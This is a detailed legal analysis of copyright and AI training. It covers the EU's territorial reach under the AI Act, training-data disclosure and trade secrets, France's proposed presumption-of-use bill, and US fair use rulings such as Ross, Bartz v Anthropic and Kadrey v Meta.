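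Developers can move their training to a country with more favourable copyright law. *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), calls this forum shopping.

EU copyright is easier to apply to material that a company makes available online, because the audience may be in the EU even if the servers are not. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* recalls an earlier opinion by Advocate General Szpunar on a television broadcast aimed at viewers outside the EU. He thought that a member state's copyright law could apply to the broadcast's retransmission online if people in the EU could watch it. The case ended without a judgment. Even if the Court of Justice adopted his view, that would not settle whether EU copyright applies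 to training copies made abroad, because no audience in the EU sees them.

The same difference between copying and publishing matters in *Like Company*, the Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Guadamuz, Szpunar asked at the hearing which country's law governs training abroad, and Google answered that Hungarian law could not apply to it. Szpunar concluded in his opinion that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's use of news articles without breaching the principle of territoriality. That is easier to defend for a chatbot's answers, which reach readers in Hungary, than for training abroad.

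In a separate part of the opinion, on hypothetical matters, he considered whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the EU. The judges can therefore decide the case without settling how far EU copyright reaches.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a case involving a model trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, a London company, over its image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures listed in LAION's public dataset. Getty claimed that the training infringed its copyright, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom.

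Getty then relied on a British rule against importing and distributing infringing copies. The rule also covers an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article and that Stability had imported it by offering it for download.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so the rule could in principle apply to a file of model weights. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but she found that the weights did not store the photographs and never had. She held that they were therefore not an infringing copy, and the copyright claim failed. Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks that older versions of the model sometimes added to the images they generated. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the import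 question.

The London ruling does not bind any court in the EU, and the Munich judges who ruled on song lyrics saw the issue differently. But their approach helps only authors whose works a model has memorised. An illustrator whose drawings merely helped to adjust the weights would probably have no copyright claim in London or Munich.

The AI Act matters most to her. The table assumes that a developer copies works whose owners have validly opted out and that its model memorises none of them.

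| Where the developer makes the copies | Where it offers the model | Does the copying infringe copyright in the EU? | Does the AI Act's opt-out duty cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | The EU | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Only the United States | Yes | No |
| Virginia | The EU | No | Only on the wider reading of the Act |
| Virginia | Only the United States | No | No |

### Recital 106

The wider reading comes from recital 106 in the AI Act's preamble. Under it, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training takes place. This is meant to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) notes that this extension refers explicitly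 to the policy duty, not to the separate duty to publish a summary of training content.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify this rule. EAPIL reports that a growing number of scholars see a "market entry requirement", under which EU copyright law applies to models from abroad once they are on the EU market. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, describes a market ban on systems whose developers have not met EU requirements. If copyright law itself applied, the illustrator could sue the developer for damages, but if the rule is a condition for selling models, the AI Office is mainly responsible for enforcing it. The second view fits the Act better, because the Act's preamble leaves the enforcement of copyright law unchanged.

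The main objection is that a recital is not an operative rule. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) explains that recitals give the reasons for a law and help judges interpret its articles, but lack the articles' legal force. It also argues that recital 106 is in tension with Article 53. The Court of Justice has long held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions.

Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. Since EU copyright law does not forbid copying in Virginia, a company could argue that its policy need not mention copying there. The recital would then add a duty that the article does not contain. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that the Amsterdam copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity. In his policy paper *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*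 (2025), Quintais also asks whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe's borders.

The wider reading has some odd results. Suppose a company in Virginia trains on an American newspaper that has blocked AI crawlers, and an American court finds this to be fair use. After *Kwantum*, EU copyright also protects the newspaper's articles, so its block may well count as an opt-out under the CDSM Directive. If the company then offered its model in Spain, the AI Office could object to copying that was lawful where it happened and involved nobody in the EU. Other large markets could also impose their own conditions, and developers would then have to follow the strictest ones everywhere or train separate models.

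But Article 53(1)(c) is less clear than the objection assumes. It also requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs, and a publisher's opt-out is the same whether the crawler runs in Dublin or Virginia. A judge can therefore use Recital 106 to choose between two possible readings of the article, which is a normal use of a recital. Parliament and the Council adopted the recital together with the article, so there is little doubt about what they wanted.

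The narrow reading would also make the duty rather pointless. The duty would mainly bind developers that copy works in the EU, who must already respect opt-outs under copyright law. These developers would have another reason to leave the EU, because they would have to document their compliance while competitors that trained abroad would not.

The Court accepted a similar rule for cosmetics in 2016. It held that the EU's sales ban could cover ingredients that companies had tested on animals outside the EU to satisfy foreign law, if the companies used the results to show that the product was safe for the EU market. The EU did not need to regulate foreign laboratories, because it could decide what is sold in its own market. By the same logic, it can refuse to admit models whose developers ignored opt-outs abroad. But the cosmetics ban was in the operative part of the law, whereas the AI Act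 mentions training abroad only in its preamble.

The wider reading seems more likely to prevail, because it is consistent with the article's wording and necessary to achieve its purpose. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding a clause to Article 53.

Senftleben thinks that making developers respect opt-outs and pay for works before training will probably impede AI innovation. In his chapter in *Navigating the (Legal) Challenges of the Artificial Intelligence Era*, edited by Arezzo (2026), he adds that society has an interest in culturally diverse AI. He would rather make providers pay when they bring a finished system to market. This would avoid much of the territorial problem, because the sale takes place in the EU wherever the training happened.

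### Whether the Charter requires the wider reach

Article 17(2) of the Charter probably does not require the EU to police training abroad. It protects rights that ordinary law has already created, and EU copyright has never given authors power over copying outside the EU. For much the same reason, a perfume maker could not use the Charter to demand copyright in a scent. *Coty Germany* and *Safarov* concerned help with enforcing rights that the law already recognised, so they do not oblige the EU to extend those rights abroad.

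An author could make a better argument from the opt-out itself. Article 4 of the CDSM Directive is easier to justify under the Charter because authors can opt out. She could argue that if developers can avoid every opt-out by training outside the EU, the safeguard protects her little and the exception no longer strikes a fair balance. But Article 4 does not cause this loss of protection, because developers could still train abroad if the EU repealed the exception.

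Repealing Article 53(1)(c) would likewise differ greatly from deleting the opt-out, because it would remove only a public authority's help and leave authors' copyright untouched. An author might complain that the EU had abandoned an effective safeguard, but she would struggle to show that the EU had limited her property.

The Charter permits the EU to apply the duty to models trained abroad, provided that the restriction on providers' freedom to conduct a business satisfies the Article 52(1) test. A level playing field is a legitimate aim, and a company can avoid the duty by staying out of the EU market. The burden also looks moderate for companies whose crawlers already obey robots.txt. The EU could defend the rule on these grounds even if Article 17(2) did not exist, just as it defends safety rules for imported toys. Protecting authors' property is an additional reason, though a slightly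 awkward one when the copying takes place where EU copyright does not apply.

The Charter's clarity requirement, which protected American musicians against Ireland in *RAAP*, could also protect an American AI company against the Commission. If the AI Office fined a provider only for ignoring opt-outs while training abroad, the provider could argue that the duty appears in a recital and not clearly in the article. Most big developers, though not Meta, have made this challenge less attractive for themselves by signing a code whose crawling rules make no exception for crawlers outside the EU.

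## Training-data disclosure and trade secrets

An author who suspects that a developer trained on her novel despite an opt-out has to prove it, but usually only the developer knows what was in the training data. The AI Act therefore requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of that data. Developers can object that the makeup of their datasets is a trade secret, and trade secrets are arguably intellectual property. If so, Article 17(2) of the Charter protects the developer's interest in secrecy as well as the author's copyright.

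### What the summary reveals

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the training-data summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models must also publish one. According to Recital 107 in the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. Under the same recital, it should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", taking due account of trade secrets.

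The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary. The provider identifies itself and its model, names any existing model that it modified, and gives the size of its training data in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The provider also describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Most of the form concerns the sources of the data, and the detail required depends on the source.

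| Source | What the provider must name | What it may describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets that somebody else compiled | Each dataset that exceeds 3% of all such material for one type of content, such as text or images | Smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Only the type of content | No description required |
| Other private datasets | Those that are publicly known | The rest |
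| Pages that its own crawlers collected | The crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (for small companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower) | The other websites |
| Its users' data | The kinds of services that collected it | The data itself |
| Text or images that AI models generated for training | The models, if they are on the market | Models that are not on the market |
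| Anything else, such as books that the provider scanned | Nothing | All of it |

The summary's mandatory fields do not cover material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which is suing Google, therefore could not use a summary to find out anything about the retrieval of its articles.

A newspaper with a large website will probably find its domain on the list, but the list won't show which articles the developer took. A local news site with a few thousand articles also has a reasonable chance of being listed, because most websites are tiny and it may well be in the top tenth. If the developer is a small company, the list stops at 1,000 domains and will hardly ever include the local site.

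Whether a novelist can find out that her books were used for training depends on how the provider got them. If they came from a large public dataset, the provider must name it, and she can search it. If the provider scanned printed copies, she may learn only that it used English fiction. An illustrator may recognise a client's domain among those disclosed without knowing whether the crawler copied the page with her drawing. Authors therefore learn more about datasets that were already public than about collections the provider put together itself.

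The Commission accepts in its notice that rightholders need information about training data to exercise their rights under Article 17(2) and their right to an effective remedy. It still decided against requiring details of individual works, because Article 53(1)(d) calls only for a summary. For domains not on the list, it recommends but does not require that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped a particular site and used it for training.

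### The summaries published by January 2026

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four published summaries, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the Swiss National AI Initiative, the open collaboration project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had published a document that resembled the template but did not call the document a summary under the AI Act.

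The researchers scored all five documents against 242 criteria. The Swiss summary scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33 and 25 per cent. Microsoft wrote in the field on whether it had used public data that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, so an author may be unable to find her work even when the score is high. Bria got an A for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little detail. SpeakLeash built its model by further training one from Mistral, and anyone who modifies a model has to describe only the data they added. Mistral had apparently published no summary, so readers could not look up what data the original model was trained on.

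Some of the missing summaries were not yet due, because providers have extra time for older models, as they do with the copyright policy. But Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many of the big companies had released updated models since the summary duty took effect. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still trying to understand the requirements.

The study also describes a period when providers could ignore the duty without penalty because the AI Office could not yet enforce it. The Office now has the same powers over this duty as over copyright policies, and can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly.

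### Whether a list of sources can be secret

The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is not generally known in the relevant trade and has commercial value because it is secret, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's list of pages used for training may still qualify if every page on it is public. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, explains that a combination of public items can itself be secret, such as a customer database assembled from public sources.

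A full list of training sources could qualify as a trade secret on this basis. Developers put a lot of work into deciding which sites to keep and which to discard, and a rival could copy those decisions from the list. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee disagreed in its 2026 report, stating that mere information about the third-party content a developer used is not a trade secret under EU law. That goes too far for a full list, but it is convincing for a single entry, because rivals learn almost nothing when a developer confirms that it trained on one particular novel.

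Keeping the list secret may also be valuable partly because it prevents authors from suing. It would be strange for the law to count this as commercial value. The Trade Secrets Directive also has an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

The directive leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets for reasons of public interest, so the EU could require full lists of training data without amending it. Recital 107 makes it harder to read such a duty into the current AI Act, but it would not prevent a new law from imposing one. A developer challenging such a law would have to rely on the Charter.

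### Property, business freedom or neither

There is some support for treating trade secrets as intellectual property under Article 17(2). TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, covers "undisclosed information" alongside copyright and patents. The Charter's Explanations do not name trade secrets, but the "associated rights" they list could include them.

The main argument against treating trade secrets as intellectual property is that they give their holder no exclusive right. The holder can act against someone who steals the information, but not against a rival who independently works out the same thing. IPPT's textbook chapter *Trade Secrets* explains that this limit preserves the incentive to patent. A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right in a technology but requires disclosing it to the public, and a company that could get the same right while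 keeping the technology secret would have no reason to disclose it.

EU legislation often mentions trade secrets and intellectual property separately. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) refers to "trade secrets or intellectual property", and the AI Act's confidentiality rule lists both. This is weak evidence that they are distinct, because legislators often list overlapping things to be safe. Korycińska-Rządca's *Balancing Interests in Trade Secrets Protection under EU Law* analyses trade secrets through privacy, the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom to choose an occupation.

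Article 16 of the Charter, the freedom to conduct a business, seems the best fit for trade secrets. A secret that a company already has might also count as a possession under the general property guarantee in Article 17(1), but it lacks the exclusivity that makes copyright a form of intellectual property.

The classification would matter most if the EU required companies to publish their lists, because publication destroys a secret completely. If the secret is property, forced publication looks like deprivation, and the company could claim fair compensation. Its case would be much weaker under Article 16, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld an EU rule that let any broadcaster show short news extracts from football matches to which Sky held exclusive rights, even though Sky could charge only for the direct cost of providing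 access. The Court noted that public authorities may limit the freedom to conduct a business in a broad range of ways.

Sky also invoked its right to property. The Court rejected this claim because Sky acquired the broadcasting rights after the EU introduced the rule. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains a model after a disclosure duty takes effect could hardly argue that the duty deprived it of its trade secret. The objection would be much stronger for models already on the market.

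### Who may see the secret

A company can show a trade secret to a judge or an official without publishing it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and an Austrian statute generally ruled out access to such information where it would compromise a trade secret.

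A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the applicant needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the same period to check her own. The list would have involved other people's data as well as the company's secrets.

The Court of Justice held that EU law precludes a national rule that excludes access in this way. According to the Court's press release, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. An algorithm alone would not be a clear enough explanation, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result could help.

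If the same approach applied to training data, a developer could not decide for itself that secrecy justifies refusing an author's request. But the woman in Vienna had a statutory right to an explanation, whereas EU copyright law does not give authors a right to learn from a developer whether it used their works.

The directive on enforcing intellectual property rights offers a partial substitute. A judge can order the other side to produce evidence it controls, subject to the protection of confidential information. An author must first present reasonably available evidence sufficient to support her claim. This is feasible if a chatbot reproduces a page of her novel, but an author whose work left no visible trace in the output may be unable to meet the requirement.

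If a copyright case involves a developer's trade secrets about its training data, the judge has to protect them during the proceedings. The Trade Secrets Directive lets courts limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. This rule applies to lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, but judges could use a similar arrangement in a copyright case.

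Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property in the information they receive, including the technical documentation that the AI Office can request from providers. This documentation is more detailed than the public summary and covers where the data came from and how the provider obtained and selected it.

Article 78 requires those who receive the information to keep it confidential. It does not reduce what a provider has to publish, so a company cannot rely on it to leave a field of the template empty. However, it prevents authors from seeing the documentation and using it to investigate whether their own works were used. The AI Office can read the documentation but does not investigate individual works.

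### Whether the Charter requires lists of works

Some lawyers argue that the lack of transparency about training data breaches the Charter. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy to everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. An author cannot use that remedy if she cannot find out about the violation, and her copyright then gives her little protection in practice. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in the French law journal La Semaine Juridique, argues that opaque training data defeats the right to a remedy and empties intellectual property of its substance.

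On this argument, the EU must require developers to list every protected work they use. The European Parliament's committee wants an itemised list of works used in both training and retrieval. It suggests that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs, could notify rightholders when their works appear on the list.

*Coty Germany*, in which the Court of Justice rejected a rule that let banks withhold an account holder's name, gives this argument some support. The comparison is imperfect because the Court only had to remove an obstacle to disclosing a name the bank already had, whereas an order to publish lists would create a new duty for companies. No EU rule currently protects these companies from a judge's request for evidence.

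Article 47 also leaves open how to solve the problem. National procedures must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to enforce EU rights. An author with no access to evidence can argue that they do, but publishing lists is only one of several ways a legislature or court could help her.

Developers would object that lists of training data are too expensive to produce. A developer cannot tell which of its billions of pages are protected or who owns them, but it could avoid this problem by listing the web address of every page. Suppose it trained on 10 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each. The list would have 10 billion entries and, at 100 bytes per address, would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Matching addresses to works would be the expensive part. If a fan had posted a novelist's chapter on a forum, for example, the list would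 show only the address of the forum page.

The objection about secrecy has more force, since a complete public list reveals more to competitors than any other form of disclosure. The EU would also struggle to show that publication is necessary, because a less restrictive measure exists. An author could submit a passage or a web address to the developer and learn whether it was in the training data. Searching by passage would also find a chapter posted on a forum, which a list of addresses would not. To stop rivals from reconstructing the dataset with millions of queries, the search tool could be open only to verified rightholders, or the EUIPO could run it.

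The Commission already recommends that AI providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped particular web domains. Making this compulsory and extending it to passages of text would give authors most of the information a full public list could, while revealing far fewer trade secrets. The Court of Justice has accepted a comparable duty by allowing Italy to require online services to supply the data that press publishers need to negotiate their fees. I expect the Charter would easily permit a compulsory search tool, but a full public list would be much harder to justify. The Charter probably requires that authors have some workable way to get evidence, but not a specific one.

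### Presuming that the developer used the work

A legislature could also leave trade secrets protected and change the burden of proof. France has come closest to this. According to a summary by the Sénat, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*, national talks between rightholders and AI companies had failed to reach a shared solution. In December 2025, senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues proposed a law on evidence.

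The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) contains the text that the Senate passed unanimously on 8 April 2026. The bill would apply to civil cases about copyright and related rights. If an indication makes it plausible that an AI provider used a protected work, the judge would presume that it did unless the provider proves otherwise. The indication can concern the system's development, deployment or output. The presumption would also apply to lawsuits already under way when the law takes effect.

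The bill has since stalled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. In June, Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reported that more than a hundred amendments had made a debate that month unlikely. The culture committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day the deputies ran out of time before reaching the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

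France's Council of State (Conseil d'État), which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, found no constitutional or European obstacle to the presumption. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) treats the presumption as a rule of evidence, a matter EU law leaves largely to the member states. To keep it one, the Council advised the senators to replace "exploited" with "used", because French law associates exploitation with the reproduction right, which only the EU can define.

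The Council of State also stressed that the presumption concerns use, not infringement. A developer that fails to rebut it can still argue that the mining exception covered the use. The judge would then have to consider whether access was lawful, whether the author had validly opted out and whether the use passes the three-step test. In the Council's view, the bill serves the right to property and puts the parties on a more equal footing, because only the provider has the information.

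In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), one of the judgments the Council relied on, a French family blamed a hepatitis B vaccine for a relative's multiple sclerosis. The Court of Justice allowed judges to infer the link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but not to treat certain facts as always proving it. The French bill seems compatible with this limit, because the judge has to assess plausibility in each case and the provider can respond. The Court was also applying a directive that expressly put the burden of proof on the victim, and the EU's copyright directives contain no such rule.

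Critics mainly object that no company can prove a negative. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts more lawsuits and a handicap for French AI. Industry groups have warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, though Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they gave no examples.

A developer that keeps its data can provide the proof by searching that data for the novel and letting a court-appointed expert confirm the result. The Council of State thinks this is possible while respecting business secrecy. A company that builds on somebody else's model is in a worse position because it never saw the data. It can bring the model's developer into the case under French procedure, but this will be cumbersome if the developer is abroad.

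Developers that have deleted their training data have the strongest objection to the presumption. The mining exception allows them to keep copies only as long as the mining requires, so a company may have deleted its dataset to comply. If a law passed in 2027 applied to pending lawsuits, that company would have to rebut the presumption without the files it was right to delete. A court could reasonably find this disproportionate. Applying the presumption only to models trained after the law takes effect would be fairer, because their developers would know to keep records.

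*Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead of one. Counting indications seems the wrong way to judge their strength. A chatbot that recites a page of a novel provides one very strong indication, whereas one that can summarise the plot and name the characters provides several weak ones, since it could have learned all this from reviews.

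Two other amendments would have narrowed the presumption:

- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC9*, proposed to exempt providers that meet their transparency duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. The committee rejected this. A provider can fill in the whole template without an author learning whether it used her book, so the exemption would have left her with the same problem.
- Bothorel's *Amendement N° AC8* (2026) would have limited the presumption to rightholders who had opted out. This is more reasonable, because the mining exception usually defeats the claims of those who did not. But it would also exclude an author whose books the developer took from a pirate site, where the exception does not apply.

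The European Parliament's committee recommended an EU-wide presumption that would instead apply when a provider has not fully met its transparency duties, including the proposed itemised list. The author would not need any indication that the model used her work, and a provider that lost would pay her reasonable legal costs. The presumption would be a sensible incentive to disclose if it took effect only after a serious failure to do so. If one missing entry were enough, anybody could sue over any work, and the penalty would be out of proportion to the mistake. An EU rule would at least avoid different presumptions in the 27 member states.

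Neither version would help the freelance illustrator much. If an image model imitates her style when a user types her name, a French judge might find it plausible that the provider trained on her drawings, and the provider might be unable to disprove it. But if her clients published the drawings on open websites without an opt-out, the mining exception would probably cover the training.

A novelist with a valid opt-out is better placed, unless the provider trained its model in Virginia. The Council of State considers that the presumption can apply wherever the provider developed the model, but only to damage in France. The novelist would still have to identify an act that infringes copyright in France, such as an answer that reproduces her text.

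## The United States: copyright as a means to public benefit

A French novelist whose books a developer copied in Virginia would need American law to challenge the copying itself. American copyright also has a constitutional basis, but a very different one. Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power "to promote the Progress of Science" by granting authors exclusive rights in their writings for limited times. Lawyers call this passage the Progress Clause. In 1787, "science" meant knowledge in general.

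### A power that Congress need not use

The Progress Clause appears in the same list as the powers to coin money and set up post offices. The clause allows Congress to create copyright but does not require it, so nobody can ask a court to make Congress protect a kind of work it has left out.

Congress has long excluded some works, authors and uses from copyright. The first federal copyright statute, in 1790, covered only maps, charts and books by American citizens and residents. Nonresident foreign authors could not get copyright until 1891, so American publishers lawfully reprinted Charles Dickens without paying him. Sound recordings got federal copyright only in 1972. Even now, an FM station can play a record without paying the performers or the producer. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice held in *RAAP* that Article 17(2) of the Charter protects the right to that kind of payment.

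The Supreme Court held in *Wheaton v Peters* (1834) that copyright in published works comes from statute. Henry Wheaton had published the Court's decisions with his own notes, and Richard Peters, his successor as the Court's reporter, brought out a cheap condensed edition. Wheaton argued that authors had a perpetual property right that existed before any statute. The Court found instead that Congress had created the right in 1790, so authors had to meet the conditions it set.

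The Supreme Court explained the purpose of copyright in later judgments. In *Sony* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder, and the Court held that viewers could record television programmes to watch later. It described copyright as a means to a public purpose, not "primarily designed to provide a special private benefit". In *Feist* (1991), a telephone company sued a rival for copying its directory. The Court held that an alphabetical list of names and numbers is not original, and that copyright does not exist mainly to reward authors' labour.

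*Feist* also held that the Constitution itself requires originality. Congress therefore cannot use the Progress Clause to protect an unoriginal database merely because somebody invested in it, a kind of protection the EU introduced in 1996. The Progress Clause can thus limit how much protection Congress grants, unlike Article 17(2), which can require a legislature to grant more.

The Supreme Court has usually left it to Congress to judge what promotes progress. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), it upheld a law that added twenty years to existing copyrights, even though a longer term could not encourage authors who had already died to write more. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), it let Congress restore copyright in foreign works that Americans had been free to use.

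Public benefit matters more in individual disputes. In *Google v Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code for its Android phones. The Supreme Court held that this was fair use and told judges to consider the public benefits of copying when they assess the harm to the copyright owner, which is part of the fair use test.

### The four factors

Judges developed fair use over more than a century before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. Any kind of use can qualify, unlike under the EU's closed list of exceptions. Judges weigh four factors:

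1. The purpose and character of the use. A use is "transformative" if its purpose differs from that of the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. Novels get more protection than factual texts.
3. How much the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The defendant has to prove fair use. In three cases about AI training, judges decided fair use without a full trial. The table shows which side they thought each factor favored.

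| Factor | *Ross*, on appeal | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: library of pirated books | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Against | For | Against | For |
| Market effect | Against | For | Against | For, because the authors lacked evidence |
| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

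### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Like *Wheaton v Peters*, the first American appeal on AI training concerned notes on judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judgments. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a question and four to six passages rated from great to irrelevant. Thousands of the questions were based on Westlaw's headnotes. Ross's system showed users only text from public judgments, not the headnotes.

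In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He had largely left the case to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind. The nature of the headnotes and the amount copied favoured Ross, but Bibas gave most weight to the effect on the market. According to the law firm FKKS, he thought Ross threatened both Westlaw itself and the chance to sell headnotes as training data.

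The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

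According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court went through the fair use factors and found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find law. Ross pointed to earlier cases in which companies had copied software to make their own programs work with it. Those companies had needed to copy, but Ross could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

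Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports that Ross told the appeal judges its copying "radically promoted scientific progress". This argument relied on the purpose of copyright, and it failed. A company that copied a competitor's notes to save time can hardly claim that progress depended on the copying.

The same court had been more sympathetic to a copier in April. It found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use when it republished technical standards that had become part of the law. The organisation behind the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes, while Thomson Reuters had much better evidence of harm to its own market.

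### Bartz v Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files as a permanent library and trained language models on some of them.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco assessed these acts separately. He held that training was fair use because a model that writes new text serves a very different purpose from a novel. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. Building a library from pirated books was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought them and each download replaced a sale.

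Alsup's separation of training from how Anthropic obtained the books resembles the EU's requirement of lawful access, although he derived it from the four fair use factors. In practice, it meant that obtaining the books the way it did cost Anthropic more than training on them. Statutory damages in the US can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, whatever the author's loss. After Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of other rightholders, Anthropic faced claims over about 480,000 books, with theoretical maximum damages of $72 billion.

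Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. It includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so a French novelist whose publisher never registered her books there would get nothing.

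### Kadrey v Meta

Thirteen authors, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from shadow libraries. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court decided for Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, of which they had almost no evidence.

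He gave the piracy less weight than Alsup had, because he thought the downloads had to be judged by their purpose, which was training. He also stressed that the ruling bound only these thirteen authors, and he expected that training without permission would often be unlawful if other authors brought better evidence.

### Why the judges disagree about market harm

The judges considered three ways in which training could hurt authors.

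Training can produce a direct substitute, and Ross lost mainly for this reason. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude's answers copied their books, and Meta showed that Llama would reproduce no more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book, even when testers tried to extract more.

Authors can also lose licence fees for the training itself. Bibas counted this loss, but Alsup and Chhabria did not. Chhabria considered counting it circular, since every fair use deprives the owner of a fee that she could have charged if the use were unlawful. The same circularity arises under the EU's three-step test.

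Alsup and Chhabria disagree mainly about market dilution, in which large numbers of new works compete with existing books without copying any particular one. Alsup compared this complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will compete with today's authors. In his view, copyright encourages original works and does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria replied that one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time. He thought the market for ordinary romance or spy novels could suffer badly, and that this harm would often defeat a fair use defense.

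Both judges relied on the public purpose of copyright. If the goal is more books, a tool that makes them easier to write seems to serve it. But if cheap novels drive human novelists out of work, the public may eventually lose the books that copyright was meant to encourage. The Progress Clause cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what readers buy and whether novelists stop writing. Chhabria's view fits the wording of the fourth factor better, since the statute refers to the effect on the market without specifying that a competing work must copy anything. The older cases mostly concerned substitutes that did copy, so Alsup's view is closer to precedent. Advocate General Szpunar reasoned much as Alsup did when he applied the EU's three-step test.

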